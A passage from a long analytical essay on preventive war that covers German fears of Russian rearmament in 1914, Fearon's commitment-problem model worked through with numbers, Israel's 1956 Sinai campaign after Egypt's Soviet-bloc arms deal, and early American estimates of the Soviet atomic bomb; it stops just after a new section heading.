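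Moltke was more definite in 1914, when he told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Germany was "still more or less a match" for its enemies, but that in two or three years he would not know how to deal with them. *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war* recounts that Moltke saw no alternative to a preventive war while Germany could still fight on roughly equal terms. In May his deputy, Georg von Waldersee, judged that nobody was likely to attack Germany soon, but he saw no reason to avoid a conflict, because Germany's prospects in a European war were still good.

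The argument spread from the generals to the diplomats. By July officials were telling one another that Russia would not fight now because its armaments were not ready, but that the danger would be much greater in two years. This estimate gave them reason both to expect that Austria-Hungary could attack Serbia without Russia joining in and to accept the risk that Russia might.

The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted in February 1918 that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense". Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, quotes him as recalling the generals' claim that Germany could fight without being defeated today "but not in two years". He said this nearly four years later, when he had every reason to blame the generals. Papers from the time are better evidence that the argument reached him. Moltke wrote to him about the Russian railways in December 1913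 and again on 11 July 1914, and on 4 July the General Staff completed a paper titled "The Growing Power of Russia". Stevenson took the 30 per cent gain in speed from Moltke's letters, so that figure is itself part of the German estimate.

### How far Russia was from usable power

When Germany declared war on Russia, the Great Programme had been law for 25 days and the railway agreement was less than eight months old. Russia had the authority to spend the money but had barely begun to carry out the programme, and it had gained little of the strength that Moltke feared it would have by 1917.

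Russia planned to finish its rearmament in 1916 and 1917, but those dates are closer to when it could have finished than to when it probably would have. An army that adds half a million men also has to find officers and sergeants to train them, and a new railway needs locomotives, sidings and staff before it can carry an army on schedule. Cvetkovski (2014), in *Railways (Russian Empire)*, blames great distances, a thin population, inconsistent policy and weak industry for holding back Russian railways, and notes that the general staff's 1913 plan to improve them failed. The war was a large part of the reason for that failure, so it does not prove that Russia would have missed its dates in peacetime.

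The Russian army of 1914 performed unevenly. Its troops entered East Prussia in force on 17 August, well before the whole army had assembled and sooner than the Germans had planned for. They were short of supplies and telephones, and Russia lost an army at Tannenberg. But in the same weeks it badly defeated Austria-Hungary in Galicia. Moltke had therefore underestimated how quickly Russia could attack, though the army that attacked was far less capable against Germany than its size suggested.

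German officers thought poorly of the Russian army of 1914. Lambi's *Epilogue Conclusions* describes their view that it lacked confidence and that Germany had better artillery. Yet they seem to have had a very high opinion of the army Russia would have in 1917, as if more men and railways would cure its weaknesses in three years. In early 1913, by contrast, General Édouard de Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, favoured an early war partly because he considered Russia ready.

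The German estimate of Russia's strength in 1917 cannot be properly assessed, because no one can know how strong Russia would have been without a war. Germany treated the planned end of a building programme as the date when the force would be usable, and had little evidence about training and organisation in the intervening years.

### How much the estimate moved Germany in July

The German historian Fritz Fischer gave the strongest version of the case in the 1960s. He argued that Germany had decided on war at the meeting of December 1912 and used the Sarajevo assassination to start it before Russia became too strong. Almost no historian now accepts that Germany made the decision at that meeting. Müller's diary is hard to reconcile with the claim, and over the next year and a half Germany did little to prepare its economy for a long war.

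The remaining dispute is about July 1914. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) sets out the main positions. Trachtenberg agrees that preventive thinking shaped German policy, but he finds similar thinking among French officers and doubts that Germany set out to cause a European war. On 5 July the emperor, the chancellor and the army leaders expected Russia to stay out if Austria-Hungary moved quickly, and on 18 July Jagow still hoped to keep the war local.

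Dale Copeland replies that the resemblance to France is superficial. In his view, Germany preferred a continental war to a war confined to Serbia because this might be its last good chance to fight Russia. France and Russia, he argues, would have preferred no war at all and prepared for one only when they thought it was coming. Stephen Schuker agrees about France and adds that Germany had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. He thinks the German fear was too vague to justify the word "preventive". Robert Jervis, who introduces the debate, does not find the fear unreasonable.

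Other historians reject the preventive-war explanation. Hew Strachan holds that Moltke's ideas about preventive war played no role in July 1914. Thomas Otte holds that Bethmann Hollweg gave preventive war no thought and wanted only to keep the conflict local. Otte's view is hard to reconcile with Bethmann Hollweg's own later account, though it has some support in his actions during the first weeks of the crisis.

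Niall Ferguson, whose argument Jervis and colleagues also discuss, thinks the decisive factor was German leaders' conviction that they could not win the arms race. He adds that Germany was spending only about 3.5 per cent of its national income on its forces and could have afforded more. If he is right, German tax politics caused some of the decline that Moltke foresaw, and Germany had a remedy other than war.

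The evidence best fits Fearon's conclusion in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the preventive motive made German leaders much more willing to risk war but did not produce it by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. A government that expected to be equally strong in 1917 could have backed Austria-Hungary in the same crisis and then drawn back when Russia mobilised, but German leaders expected their position to worsen and so saw more to lose by drawing back.

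### The commitment problem

A state may fight over strength that its rival doesn't have yet because a rising rival can't bind itself not to use that strength later. This is called a *commitment problem*. War is costly to both sides, so there should be some bargain that both prefer. Russia could have promised not to use its future strength against Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but nobody could have made Russia keep the promise in 1917. Fearon's article gives the conditions under which a commitment problem leads to war.

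Suppose two states divide something worth 1 a year, such as influence over a region. They value next year's share at d times this year's, where d is a discount factor below 1. If d is 0.9, owning the whole stake for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. If they go to war, the winner takes the whole stake permanently. The declining state wins with probability p, and fighting does it damage worth c.

If it attacks now, it can expect p(now)/(1 − d) − c. With a 0.7 chance of winning and a cost of 2, that is 7 − 2 = 5.

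If the declining state waits, the most it can get this year is the whole stake, worth 1. Next year the rising state will be stronger and will offer just enough to keep the declining state from fighting. If the declining state's chance of winning has fallen to 0.3 and will stay there, that offer will be worth 3 − 2 = 1, which counts as 0.9 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9, while attacking is worth 5.

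In general the declining state attacks if

p(now)/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d × [p(next year)/(1 − d) − c].

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and collecting the terms in c gives

**p(now) − d·p(next year) > (1 − d)(1 + c(1 − d)).**

The left side is the bargaining power the declining state loses by waiting a year. The right side is what the rising state can offer in compensation this year, plus the saving from delaying the cost of war. In the example, the left side is 0.7 − 0.27 = 0.43 and the right side is 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12, so the declining state attacks. To prevent the attack, the rising state would have to give up 4.1 years' worth of the stake at once, but it has only one year's worth to give.

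Both states in this model judge the odds correctly, and both would prefer a settlement they could enforce. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, so it can choose war even if it doesn't expect an attack. This weakens Schuker's objection that Germany had no sign of future Russian hostility. As Fearon points out, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without invading anyone, and Austria-Hungary would have had to tolerate it.

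A higher cost of war, c, does less to keep the peace than one might expect, because it also weakens the declining state's position next year. Raising c from 2 to 3 lifts the right side of the formula only from 0.12 to 0.13. When c is above 3, the formula needs a correction, because fighting next year would be worth less than nothing and the declining state would accept an offer of zero. Attacking now is then worth 7 − c and waiting is worth 1, so attacking remains the better choice until c reaches 6, or six years' worth of the whole stake. The war of 1914 surely cost Germany more than anything it could have lost in the Balkans. Moltke predicted in late July that the war would wreck European civilisation for decades, so his eagerness for it is hard to explain by this calculation alone.

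### A slow decline and a delayed one

The formula depends on how much the odds change from one year to the next. The table uses the same numbers as before, with a total fall from 0.7 to 0.3 and a right side of 0.12.

| How the chance of winning falls | Left side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All in one year | 0.43 | War now |
| Evenly over seven years | 0.121 in the first year | War now, narrowly |
| Evenly over eight years | 0.115 in the first year | Peace |
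| Evenly over ten years | 0.106 in the first year | Peace |
| No change for ten years, then all at once | 0.07 at first, 0.43 just before the fall | Peace, then war |

When the fall takes ten years, the declining state's chance of winning drops by 0.04 a year, and the first step gives 0.7 − 0.9 × 0.66 = 0.106. This value shrinks with every later step, so the declining state never has a reason to attack. It ends up as weak as it would after a sudden fall, but the rising state can compensate it each year during the decline, starting with 86 per cent of the first year's stake.

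If the sudden fall comes ten years later, the declining state loses little by waiting for most of that time, so it keeps the peace. In the last year before the fall, it faces the same choice it would have faced at the start if the fall had been immediate, 0.43 against 0.12, and it attacks. The delay does not solve the commitment problem, but it is still useful because governments change and the feared programme may fail.

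Robert Powell generalised this result in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He showed that several causes of war that seem different, including preventive motives and quarrels over strategic territory, work through the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

An integration lag spreads out a power shift if each new division can fight as soon as it is trained, but only postpones the shift if nothing works until the last part is in place. Russia's Great Programme would mostly have shifted power gradually, since each year's recruits would have added some strength. A railway's effect is more abrupt, because a line with a missing bridge cannot carry an army past the gap. The German war plan made the shift more abrupt still, since it depended on beating France before the Russians arrived in strength. With a more flexible plan, Germany's chances would have declined gradually even if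 Russia had built everything on schedule.

A rising state may therefore gain by slowing its own build-up. Fearon notes that such a state can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. Railway construction is easy to observe, so Germany could have checked whether Russia was keeping a promise to build more slowly. There is no sign that either government considered such a deal, and in July 1914 Germany would have had little reason to expect it to last.

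### When the shift is uncertain

Unlike the declining state in the example, real governments have to guess when their position will worsen. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model the arrival of a new military technology as a matter of chance. In each round the two states bargain, either may start a war, and then one or both may acquire the technology. They find that when one side already has the technology, war is more likely if the expected shift in power is large, likely and durable.

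Their model differs from Fearon's, but adding chance to the formula above shows the main effect. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning has a fixed probability each year of falling from 0.7 to 0.3. The state attacks if that probability is above about 14 per cent. If the fall would be only to 0.5, the probability has to exceed 28 per cent. If the probability starts low and rises as the rival's programme advances, the declining state waits at first and attacks once the danger looks close enough.

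States in this model act on the shift in power they expect, so they can attack to prevent one that would never have come. They can also hold back and then be surprised, which Bas and Coe give as part of the reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before its first atomic test. With the numbers used here, a government that estimates the yearly probability of a shift at 20 per cent when it is 10 per cent will start a needless war.

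Bas and Coe also apply the model to the Musket Wars among the Maori of New Zealand in the early nineteenth century. European ships brought firearms to some tribes before others, and nobody could predict where the next ship would land. Tribes with muskets tried to destroy or enslave tribes without them, which Bas and Coe attribute partly to the fear that their rivals would soon be armed too. Because the next shift may favour either side, the fear of a future war is a rational reason to fight now. This account is closer than Fearon's to how Bethmann Hollweg remembered 1914, since Bethmann Hollweg spoke of a constant threat of attack and of war becoming harder to avoid.

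In both models, neither state chooses the power shift. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), let the rising state choose whether to invest in new military strength. The investment pays off only later, and the rival may not see it. If the rival can see it clearly, there is no war, because the threat of a preventive attack deters any investment that would shift power enough to justify one, and the rival tolerates smaller shifts. War becomes possible when the rival cannot see well, because a state may then try to arm in secret and its rival, knowing this, may attack on suspicion. The rival will sometimes attack a state that was not arming, and Debs and Monteiro cite the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example.

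The Russian case does not fit this model neatly. Russia's programme passed through a legislature, and the German General Staff followed it closely, so Germany had little doubt that the investment was real. But Germany could not tell how soon the money would produce an army able to defeat it. Uncertainty about the integration lag can evidently have some of the effects that Debs and Monteiro attribute to uncertainty about the investment. The same would apply to any rival's programme that is public but hard to judge from outside, including one to build advanced AI.

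In Fearon's model of arming, two equal states can build up to a level where neither gains by attacking. The model also applies to unequal states. Suppose an attacker needs one and a half times the defender's arms to win, and one state has five units while the other has four. The stronger state could attack and win if it built a sixth unit, unless the weaker state also built one. If the weaker state is certain to build, the sixth unit is wasted. But if the stronger state is certain not to build, the weaker one has no reason to build either, and the stronger state would then gain by building the sixth unit. Each state therefore builds with some probability, and war follows if the stronger state builds and the weaker one does not.

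The risk in this situation can be very small. If a unit costs a tenth of a state's yearly resources, conquest would increase the winner's resources by half, and d is 0.9, Fearon's equations give a chance of war in that round of about 1 in 40,000. When one state can build faster than the other, both may build steadily at first, with a chance of war only later in the race. These results depend on each state seeing exactly what the other has built before deciding whether to attack. Germany in 1914 could count Russia's existing divisions fairly well, but it was reacting to divisions that Russia had not yet raised.

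### Rare preemption and less rare prevention

Dan Reiter, in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), found only three preemptive wars among the interstate wars since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. That is fewer than one might expect from theories in which fear of a rival's strength readily causes war. Reiter argued that the political harm of attacking first usually outweighs the military advantage. Bethmann Hollweg was very concerned about that harm. He wanted Russia to look like the aggressor, to keep the German Social Democrats behind the war and to influence opinion in Britain.

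This is good evidence against the idea that two nervous states with their armies on alert will easily stumble into war. It is much weaker evidence about preventive war, which Reiter did not count. Both kinds of war follow what Levy, in *Preventive War*, calls "better-now-than-later" logic, but the political drawbacks of striking first affect them differently. A leader who expects an attack this week may prefer to wait so that the enemy fires first and takes the blame. A leader who fears how strong a rival will be in three years does not gain that advantage by waiting, because the rival may never attack.

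Counts that include preventive wars are much higher. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* examines 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon and classifies 29 per cent of them, about 23 wars, as preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on the definitions. If only a handful were preemptive, as Reiter found, around a quarter of these wars had a preventive element. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

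Figures that far apart show how much they depend on how scholars interpret motives. Even Reiter's three cases are disputable. His list includes the First World War, but Fearon finds that the advantage of striking first became a concern only late in the July crisis, whereas Moltke had already been talking about 1917 for months. For the Six-Day War, Bas and Coe support a controversial argument that fear of Israel's nuclear programme gave Egypt a preventive motive.

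All these figures leave out the feared power shifts that passed peacefully, some of which involved Germany. Moltke's uncle, who had led the General Staff before him, asked Bismarck for a preventive war in 1875 and 1887, and Alfred von Schlieffen asked for one in 1905, but the political leadership refused each time. The arms race of the late 1880s closely resembled the one before 1914, but Stevenson finds that it ended in a fairly stable balance, with both sides better armed than before.

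## Israel and Egypt's Soviet-bloc arms, 1955–1956

On 27 September 1955 Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, announced that his country was buying a large quantity of arms from communist Czechoslovakia. Thirteen months later Israel invaded Egypt. Much of the Russian strength Germany feared in 1914 existed only on paper, but Egypt's new aircraft began arriving within weeks of the announcement. Officials watching Egypt therefore had to estimate how long it would need to "absorb" the weapons, their word for integration.

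### What Egypt bought

*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Laron, 2007) uses Czechoslovak and Soviet archives to reconstruct Egypt's arms negotiations with the Soviet bloc. Egypt had wanted Western arms for years, but Britain and the United States expected it to join an anti-Soviet defence pact in return. On 28 February 1955 Israeli troops raided Gaza, then under Egyptian control, and killed 34 Egyptian officers and soldiers. Serious talks with the Soviet bloc began soon afterwards. In May Nasser told the Soviet ambassador he feared that an Israeli invasion would wipe out his army within 24 hours. Israeli scholars have traced the deal to contacts that began in 1953, and Laron agrees that Egypt had sought Soviet-bloc arms long before the raid. He concludes that the raid sped up the purchase without being its original cause, so Israel helped to bring about the rearmament it later feared.

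Egypt signed the agreement in Prague on 12 September. American intelligence agencies heard that the first order included 200 jet aircraft, 100 heavy tanks, six torpedo boats and two submarines. They gave these figures in *The Outlook for Egyptian Stability and Foreign Policy*, a secret estimate of 15 November 1955 that the State Department's Office of the Historian has since published. They also estimated how long Egyptian crews would need to learn to operate the submarines. But according to the Czechoslovak records that Laron cites, the final list contained twelve torpedo boats and no heavy tanks or submarines.

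The November estimate also gave the number of weapons each side had before the deal. The last column below shows what Egypt had received when war broke out in October 1956. Accounts differ on the number of aircraft, and the lower figures are from Weapons and Warfare, a military history site.

| | Egypt before the deal | Israel before the deal | Delivered to Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium tanks | 149 | 192 | about 200 |
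| Jet fighters | 52 | 29 | 86 to 120 |
| Bombers | 6 | 58 | 39 to 50 |

Egypt also received about 100 self-propelled guns and 200 armoured troop carriers. Its new bombers were Soviet Il-28 jets, while Israel's were older propeller aircraft. If Israel had bought nothing in response, Egypt would have had nearly twice as many medium tanks and about five times as many jet fighters as Israel.

But Egypt already had more jet fighters than Israel before the deal, and the Americans still thought the Israeli air force could operate over Egypt almost at will. Israel kept more of its aircraft fit to fly and had better crews. It could also call up trained reserves within 48 hours, which would make its forces about twice the size of Egypt's.

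### How long Egypt would need

American analysts made their first estimate on 12 October 1955, in *Probable Consequences of the Egyptian Arms Deal with the Soviet Bloc*, another paper published by the Office of the Historian. They thought Egyptian units would need at least a year after delivery to fight effectively with most of the equipment. This estimate assumed the best conditions, with large, long-term Soviet-bloc training missions, but the agreement provided technicians for only 90 days.

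The November estimate gave separate timelines for different types of equipment. With help from foreign technicians, Egypt could have a few tanks running within weeks of delivery and about 100 within four or five months, but it would need about a year before whole units could use them effectively. When the tanks would be "ready" therefore depended on which of these three standards an official meant. The air force would need at least six months to become a significantly greater offensive threat to Israel.

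Egypt's weaknesses in training, support and leadership were more serious than any weakness in its equipment. Its air force had 377 pilots, but American analysts considered only about 30 ready for combat in jets, and those had trained on British types. Maintenance and supply were inefficient. New fighters would do little for air defence because Egypt lacked the radar, early warning and good communications needed to direct them. Senior officers had little professional experience and spent much of their time on political duties. The analysts thought that until its units learned to use the new arms, Egypt could hold Sinai for only a very short time.

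In *Critical Aspects of the Arab-Israeli Situation*, dated 28 February 1956, the agencies estimated that Egypt would not use its new ground equipment effectively until late 1956 at the earliest, and that the jets would take at least as long. They added that Egypt could already bomb Israel. A few crews can raid a city long before an air force can support an army in battle, so the new arms endangered Israel's civilians sooner than they endangered its army.

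Like the dates for Russia's rearmament, these were earliest dates, not best estimates.

British ministers were less specific in public. On 28 March 1956 a member of parliament asked whether Egypt had received 40 jet bombers and more than 30 jet fighters, and what the government would do to restore the military balance. According to Hansard (1956), the record of parliamentary debates, the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, confirmed that aircraft had arrived and that Egyptians were training in Poland. He promised only to keep supplying limited quantities of arms. The member spoke as if delivery had already changed the balance, and Lloyd did not say in his answer when Egypt would be able to use the aircraft.

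Israeli estimates varied with the speaker and the audience. In early 1956, while Israel was asking to buy American weapons, JTA's *Byroade Seeks to Influence U.S. Against Selling Arms to Israel* reported a warning from Israeli circles in Washington that a refusal would make an Arab attack almost inevitable within a few months. Israeli military intelligence was much calmer. Laron (2009), in *Logic dictates that they may attack when they feel they can win*, found from declassified assessments that its analysts still considered the Egyptian army no match for Israel's after the arms deal. He also found Czechoslovak and Soviet reports that Egypt was having serious trouble absorbing the weapons.

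Egypt tried to hide that trouble. On 15 January 1956, it flew a formation of its new MiG-15 fighters over Cairo after what Weapons and Warfare describes as hurried conversion training. The pilots had to learn a new aircraft and use manuals in a different language. According to the aviation history site ACIG, the sudden arrival of so many unfamiliar aircraft overwhelmed an air force whose training had lagged for years.

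In the February estimate, analysts expected Israeli fear and Arab confidence to grow faster than Egypt's real strength. They also thought that some Egyptian officers would overestimate their own readiness and press Nasser to act.

### The Israeli debate

Moshe Sharett, Israel's prime minister when the deal became public, opposed starting a war. According to *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7* (Golani 2010), he expected the Arab states to accept Israel eventually if it stayed strong and did not provoke them. Moshe Dayan, the chief of the general staff, wanted to fight soon. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, had come out of retirement in February 1955 to become defence minister. He replaced Sharett as prime minister in November, and Sharett stayed on as foreign minister.

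Even Sharett used the possibility of war as a bargaining tool. In the autumn he went to Paris and Geneva to ask the Western foreign ministers for arms and a guarantee of Israel's borders. Time's *The Trojan Horse* reported that he told them Israelis were seriously thinking about a preventive war, though he hoped to God Israel would not be driven to one. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, replied that the West could not join a Middle Eastern arms race.

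The idea of preventive war was becoming more acceptable in Israel. Previously, only Herut, a right-wing nationalist party, had called for attacking Egypt before the arms arrived. JTA's *Centrist Leader Does Not Rule Out Preventive War by Israel* reported that Peretz Bernstein, the head of the General Zionists, had now written that Israel could not rule it out.

Ben-Gurion told Dayan to prepare for a war the following summer. Dayan pressed for an earlier one, arguing that Israel could win now and that every month of Egyptian training would make winning harder. In his later published diary of the campaign, he described the deal as upsetting the balance in both the number and the quality of weapons.

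The American embassy saw no sign in mid-November that the cabinet agreed. *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State*, also published by the Office of the Historian, gave two reasons for thinking the government was reluctant to start a war. First, the cabinet had reportedly decided to buy arms on a large scale, which many in Israel saw as an alternative to preventive war. Second, the army had just passed up a good pretext when Egyptian troops were on Israeli soil near Nitzana. It had not used its large force nearby to attack the Egyptian divisions in Sinai. The embassy thought the reluctance might give way if Egypt stepped up guerrilla raids or the West refused to supply arms.

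Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran, the sea route to Israel's southern port of Eilat, to Israeli ships. In December Israeli ministers declined to approve an operation to open them, and Israel then concentrated on finding weapons. On 25 January 1956 its ambassador in Washington, Abba Eban, asked Dulles for $50 million worth of arms. The Center for Israel Education records that the meeting lasted less than an hour and ended with no commitment beyond further talks. Ben-Gurion meanwhile told an American envoy, Robert Anderson, that there were limits to how long he could hold back, according to Anderson's *Message From Robert B. Anderson to the Department of State*.

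The Americans had reason to hesitate before selling arms to Israel, because most of the agencies predicted in the February estimate that even moderate sales would send the Arab states back to the Soviet bloc for more. The director of central intelligence saw about an even chance of avoiding the worst results if the sales were modest and the Arabs also received help. All agreed that large shipments would reduce but not end the pressure in Israel for preventive war.

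France supplied the arms instead. It was fighting a rebellion in Algeria and regarded Nasser as the rebels' main backer. In June 1956 French and Israeli officials met secretly at Vermars, near Paris, and agreed on a sale that included 72 Mystère jet fighters and well over a hundred tanks. That same month Ben-Gurion forced Sharett, the cabinet's strongest opponent of war, out of the government.

In July the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for a dam at Aswan, and Nasser responded by nationalising the Suez Canal Company, whose shares traded mainly in London and Paris. Britain and France began planning an invasion but lacked a pretext. Golani notes that Israel had no part in the crisis at first and that Ben-Gurion was glad to see Egypt quarrelling with someone else. According to Time.Graphics' *Franco-Israeli planning*, a timeline that cites no sources, Dayan urged an attack at the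 first opportunity that July, while Ben-Gurion preferred to wait for French support. In late October Israel, Britain and France secretly agreed that Israel would attack Egypt and that Britain and France would then intervene as if to separate the two sides.

### The new weapons in the fighting

Israeli paratroopers landed in Sinai on 29 October 1956. British and French aircraft joined in two days later, and by 5 November Israel had taken nearly the whole peninsula.

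Histories of the campaign commonly estimate that Egypt could use about 30 MiG-15s and about a dozen Il-28 bombers in combat, between a quarter and a third of those delivered. The shortage of trained crews that the Americans had identified a year earlier explains much of this gap. Reliable figures for usable tanks are harder to find, but Laron presents evidence that the army also had trouble absorbing its new weapons.

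Israel had an integration lag too. It had more new Mystères than pilots trained to fly them in combat, and French squadrons flew to Israel to help protect its cities.

The fighting was a poor test of how well Egypt had absorbed its arms. Nasser had already moved many troops out of Sinai to face a possible British and French invasion. When Britain and France began bombing, he ordered most of the rest back across the canal to keep them from being trapped. The bombing also destroyed much of his air force on the ground. A well-trained Egyptian army in the same position might also have retreated.

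Still, the American forecast holds up well. The war came almost exactly a year after the first MiGs arrived in October 1955. That was the earliest the analysts had thought the new arms might be effective, and the arms weren't effective yet. A paper published by the Wilson Center points out that Egypt could plausibly blame its 1956 defeat on having had too little time to absorb the weapons. Egypt did not have that excuse in 1967, when Israel routed its army again after more than a decade of Soviet-bloc arms and training. Israel struck first in 1967 and had kept improving its own forces, so that defeat does not prove that Egypt had failed to absorb its equipment, but it does suggest that Egypt needed far longer than a year to match Israel.

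### Was it a preventive war?

*Democracy and Preventive War* (Levy and Gochal, 2001) treats the Sinai campaign as a preventive war and uses it to challenge the claim that democracies do not fight such wars. The order of events gives this reading considerable support. Ben-Gurion told Dayan to prepare for war about nine months before Nasser nationalised the canal company, and American analysts explicitly warned of a preventive war within weeks of the arms deal. According to the military historian Hammel, one of Israel's three immediate aims in October 1956 was to destroy much of the Egyptian army's offensive strength.

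The other two aims were to eliminate guerrilla bases in Gaza and to reopen the Straits of Tiran. Israeli leaders publicly justified the war by pointing to the guerrilla raids, which they described as eight years of "mini-war" by the Arab states. Tal (2009), in *Israel's Road to the 1956 War*, notes that many scholars have accepted this explanation. But Israel had lived with the raids for most of those eight years without launching an invasion, and in the weeks before the war the worst violence was on the border with Jordan, not Egypt. The raids made war easier to justify and kept tempers high, but they do not explain why Israel invaded Sinai when it did.

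The dispute over the straits is a more plausible cause of the war. Ben-Gurion had threatened to open them by force before the arms deal, and free passage was one of Israel's few lasting gains from the war. Yet the cabinet had refused to fight for them in December 1955, when Egypt was weaker. Quillette's *Reshaping the Middle East* (2026) argues that free passage was the stated aim, but that the war's planners meant to rearrange the whole region. Ben-Gurion did bring ideas for redrawing the borders of Jordan and Lebanon to the secret talks in France, though his partners showed little interest.

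Another explanation for the war is domestic. *The domestic sources of Israel's decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign* (2015) traces it to an economic crisis that followed mass immigration in 1948–1951. It argues that by 1953–1956 Ben-Gurion, his party's bosses and the army had formed a coalition whose members each expected to gain from a war. One piece of American evidence fits this account. According to the October estimate, the Israeli general staff had recommended expelling Egypt from the Gaza Strip a few months earlier, before anyone knew of the arms deal. Some of the people who argued for war because of Egypt's new weapons had already wanted at least a smaller operation.

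The timing of Israel's attack is the strongest evidence against a purely preventive motive. American analysts had expected Israel to be most tempted to attack in the spring and early summer of 1956, and less so afterwards as Egypt grew stronger. Israel instead attacked in the autumn, when Egypt had received more equipment and had more time to train, and French deliveries had eased Israel's own shortage. Since the spring, Britain and France had become willing to fight alongside Israel.

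Fearon's formula, introduced in the German case, shows how such an opening can lead to war on its own. If Egypt had not been rearming, Israel's chance of winning would have stayed at 0.7, and with the same discount factor and cost of war as before, Israel would have kept the peace. But if temporary allies had raised that chance above 0.75 for one year only, attacking would have become the better choice. Without allies, attacking would also have been the better choice if Israel had expected its chance to fall by about six percentage points by the next year. A state about to lose its allies and a state whose rival is about to grow stronger both have a reason to act now, so an observer cannot tell from the decision to attack alone which reason led to it.

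In 1956 Israel had both. The arms deal best explains why Ben-Gurion and Dayan were preparing for war, and the British and French offer best explains why they went to war in October. Israel might well have waited without the offer, as it had in the spring, and Ben-Gurion would have had less reason to accept a risky part in other countries' plans if Egypt had not made the arms deal.

### Would a better estimate have changed the decision?

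Israel's leaders had a fairly good estimate of Egypt's military strength before they attacked. Their intelligence officers had told them that Egypt was no match for Israel, which was encouraging to a government already considering an attack.

Israeli ministers lacked a good long-term estimate. In the November estimate, analysts warned that Egypt had far more people than Israel and might reverse the military balance if it could absorb large amounts of Soviet equipment, but they put no date on this. If the ministers had known that Egypt would still be unable to defeat Israel eleven years later, Sharett's case for patience would have been much stronger. No analyst could have shown them that in 1955, because it depended on how well the two armies would train over the next decade and how much more the Soviet Union and France would sell.

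A better estimate of Egypt's usable strength might even have led Israel to attack sooner. Ben-Gurion worried most about Egyptian bombers reaching Israeli cities, so he insisted on French fighters and an early British and French attack on Egypt's airfields. If he had known that Egypt could use only about a dozen of its Il-28 bombers in combat, he would have needed allies less and had less reason to wait for them.

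In October 1955, American analysts judged it almost certain that neither side would start a war if both were convinced that the United States would use any means necessary, including force, against an aggressor. Such a promise would have dealt directly with the commitment problem, because it would have protected Israel whenever the Egyptian army became ready. Sharett asked for a guarantee of Israel's borders that autumn but did not get one.

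## American estimates of Soviet bombs, bombers and missiles, 1946–1961

American intelligence agencies badly misjudged Soviet nuclear forces three times in fifteen years. In 1948 they thought the Soviet Union would most probably complete its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but it tested one in August 1949. In 1956 they forecast that it would have 700 heavy bombers by mid-1959, at least three times as many as it turned out to have. In early 1960 they forecast that it would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961, but it had four.

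The same agencies had judged Egypt's progress well in 1955, when they knew how many pilots it had and which aircraft those pilots could fly. They knew far less about the Soviet Union, where foreigners were closely watched by police and barred from most of the country. The United States has since declassified many of its estimates of the Soviet Union, which show where the reasoning went wrong.

### How the agencies agreed on a number

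A National Intelligence Estimate is a forecast that the American intelligence agencies prepare together for the president and his senior officials. In the late 1940s the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates wrote the forerunners of these estimates. After 1950 a board inside the CIA drafted each estimate from material the other agencies sent. Their representatives argued over the draft, and a committee of agency heads approved it. An agency that still disagreed could say so in a footnote.

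The armed services strongly influenced the estimates. Bird and Bird note in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that government directives of the 1950s limited the CIA mainly to economic and scientific intelligence and left military intelligence to the services. The US Air Force therefore supplied much of the analysis of Soviet bombers and missiles, and its budget depended partly on how threatening those weapons looked.

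### The atomic bomb

Most of the CIA's atomic analysts were physicists and engineers who had worked on the American bomb. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, shows that their forecasts became more precise and less accurate. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted it would come before 1953. In July 1948 the director sent President Truman the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), which gave mid-1950 as the earliest date "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable.

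The analysts repeated the 1953 date on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. On 3 September an American weather aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion over the North Pacific. According to Burr (2009), the CIA's estimators had so little contact with the scientists studying the dust that they gave the 1953 date again on 20 September. Truman announced the test three days later.

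The analysts' main mistake was to conclude, from geological surveys made before the war, that a shortage of uranium ore would hold the Soviet programme back. The United States and its allies controlled nearly all the known ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent.

American analysts had good evidence that the Soviet Union had more uranium ore than they estimated. A chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal, while the whole United States produced three to five tons of calcium a year. The analysts knew this, but instead of revising their ore estimate, they used it to conclude that a programme of that size was impossible.

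Even the analysts' worst case put the first Soviet bomb too late. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviet programme had got no further than the American one in December 1942, when the first American reactor started. The first American bomb test came 31 months after that, so they gave January 1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb. But the first Soviet reactor had started in December 1946, and the Soviet test followed 32 months later. Steury considers American experience a poor guide to the Soviet timetable, because the Soviet Union had spies, German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb would work. It was a very good guide, though, to the time between first reactor and first test. The analysts' date was too late because they assumed that this stage had begun six months later than it did.

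### From one bomb to two hundred

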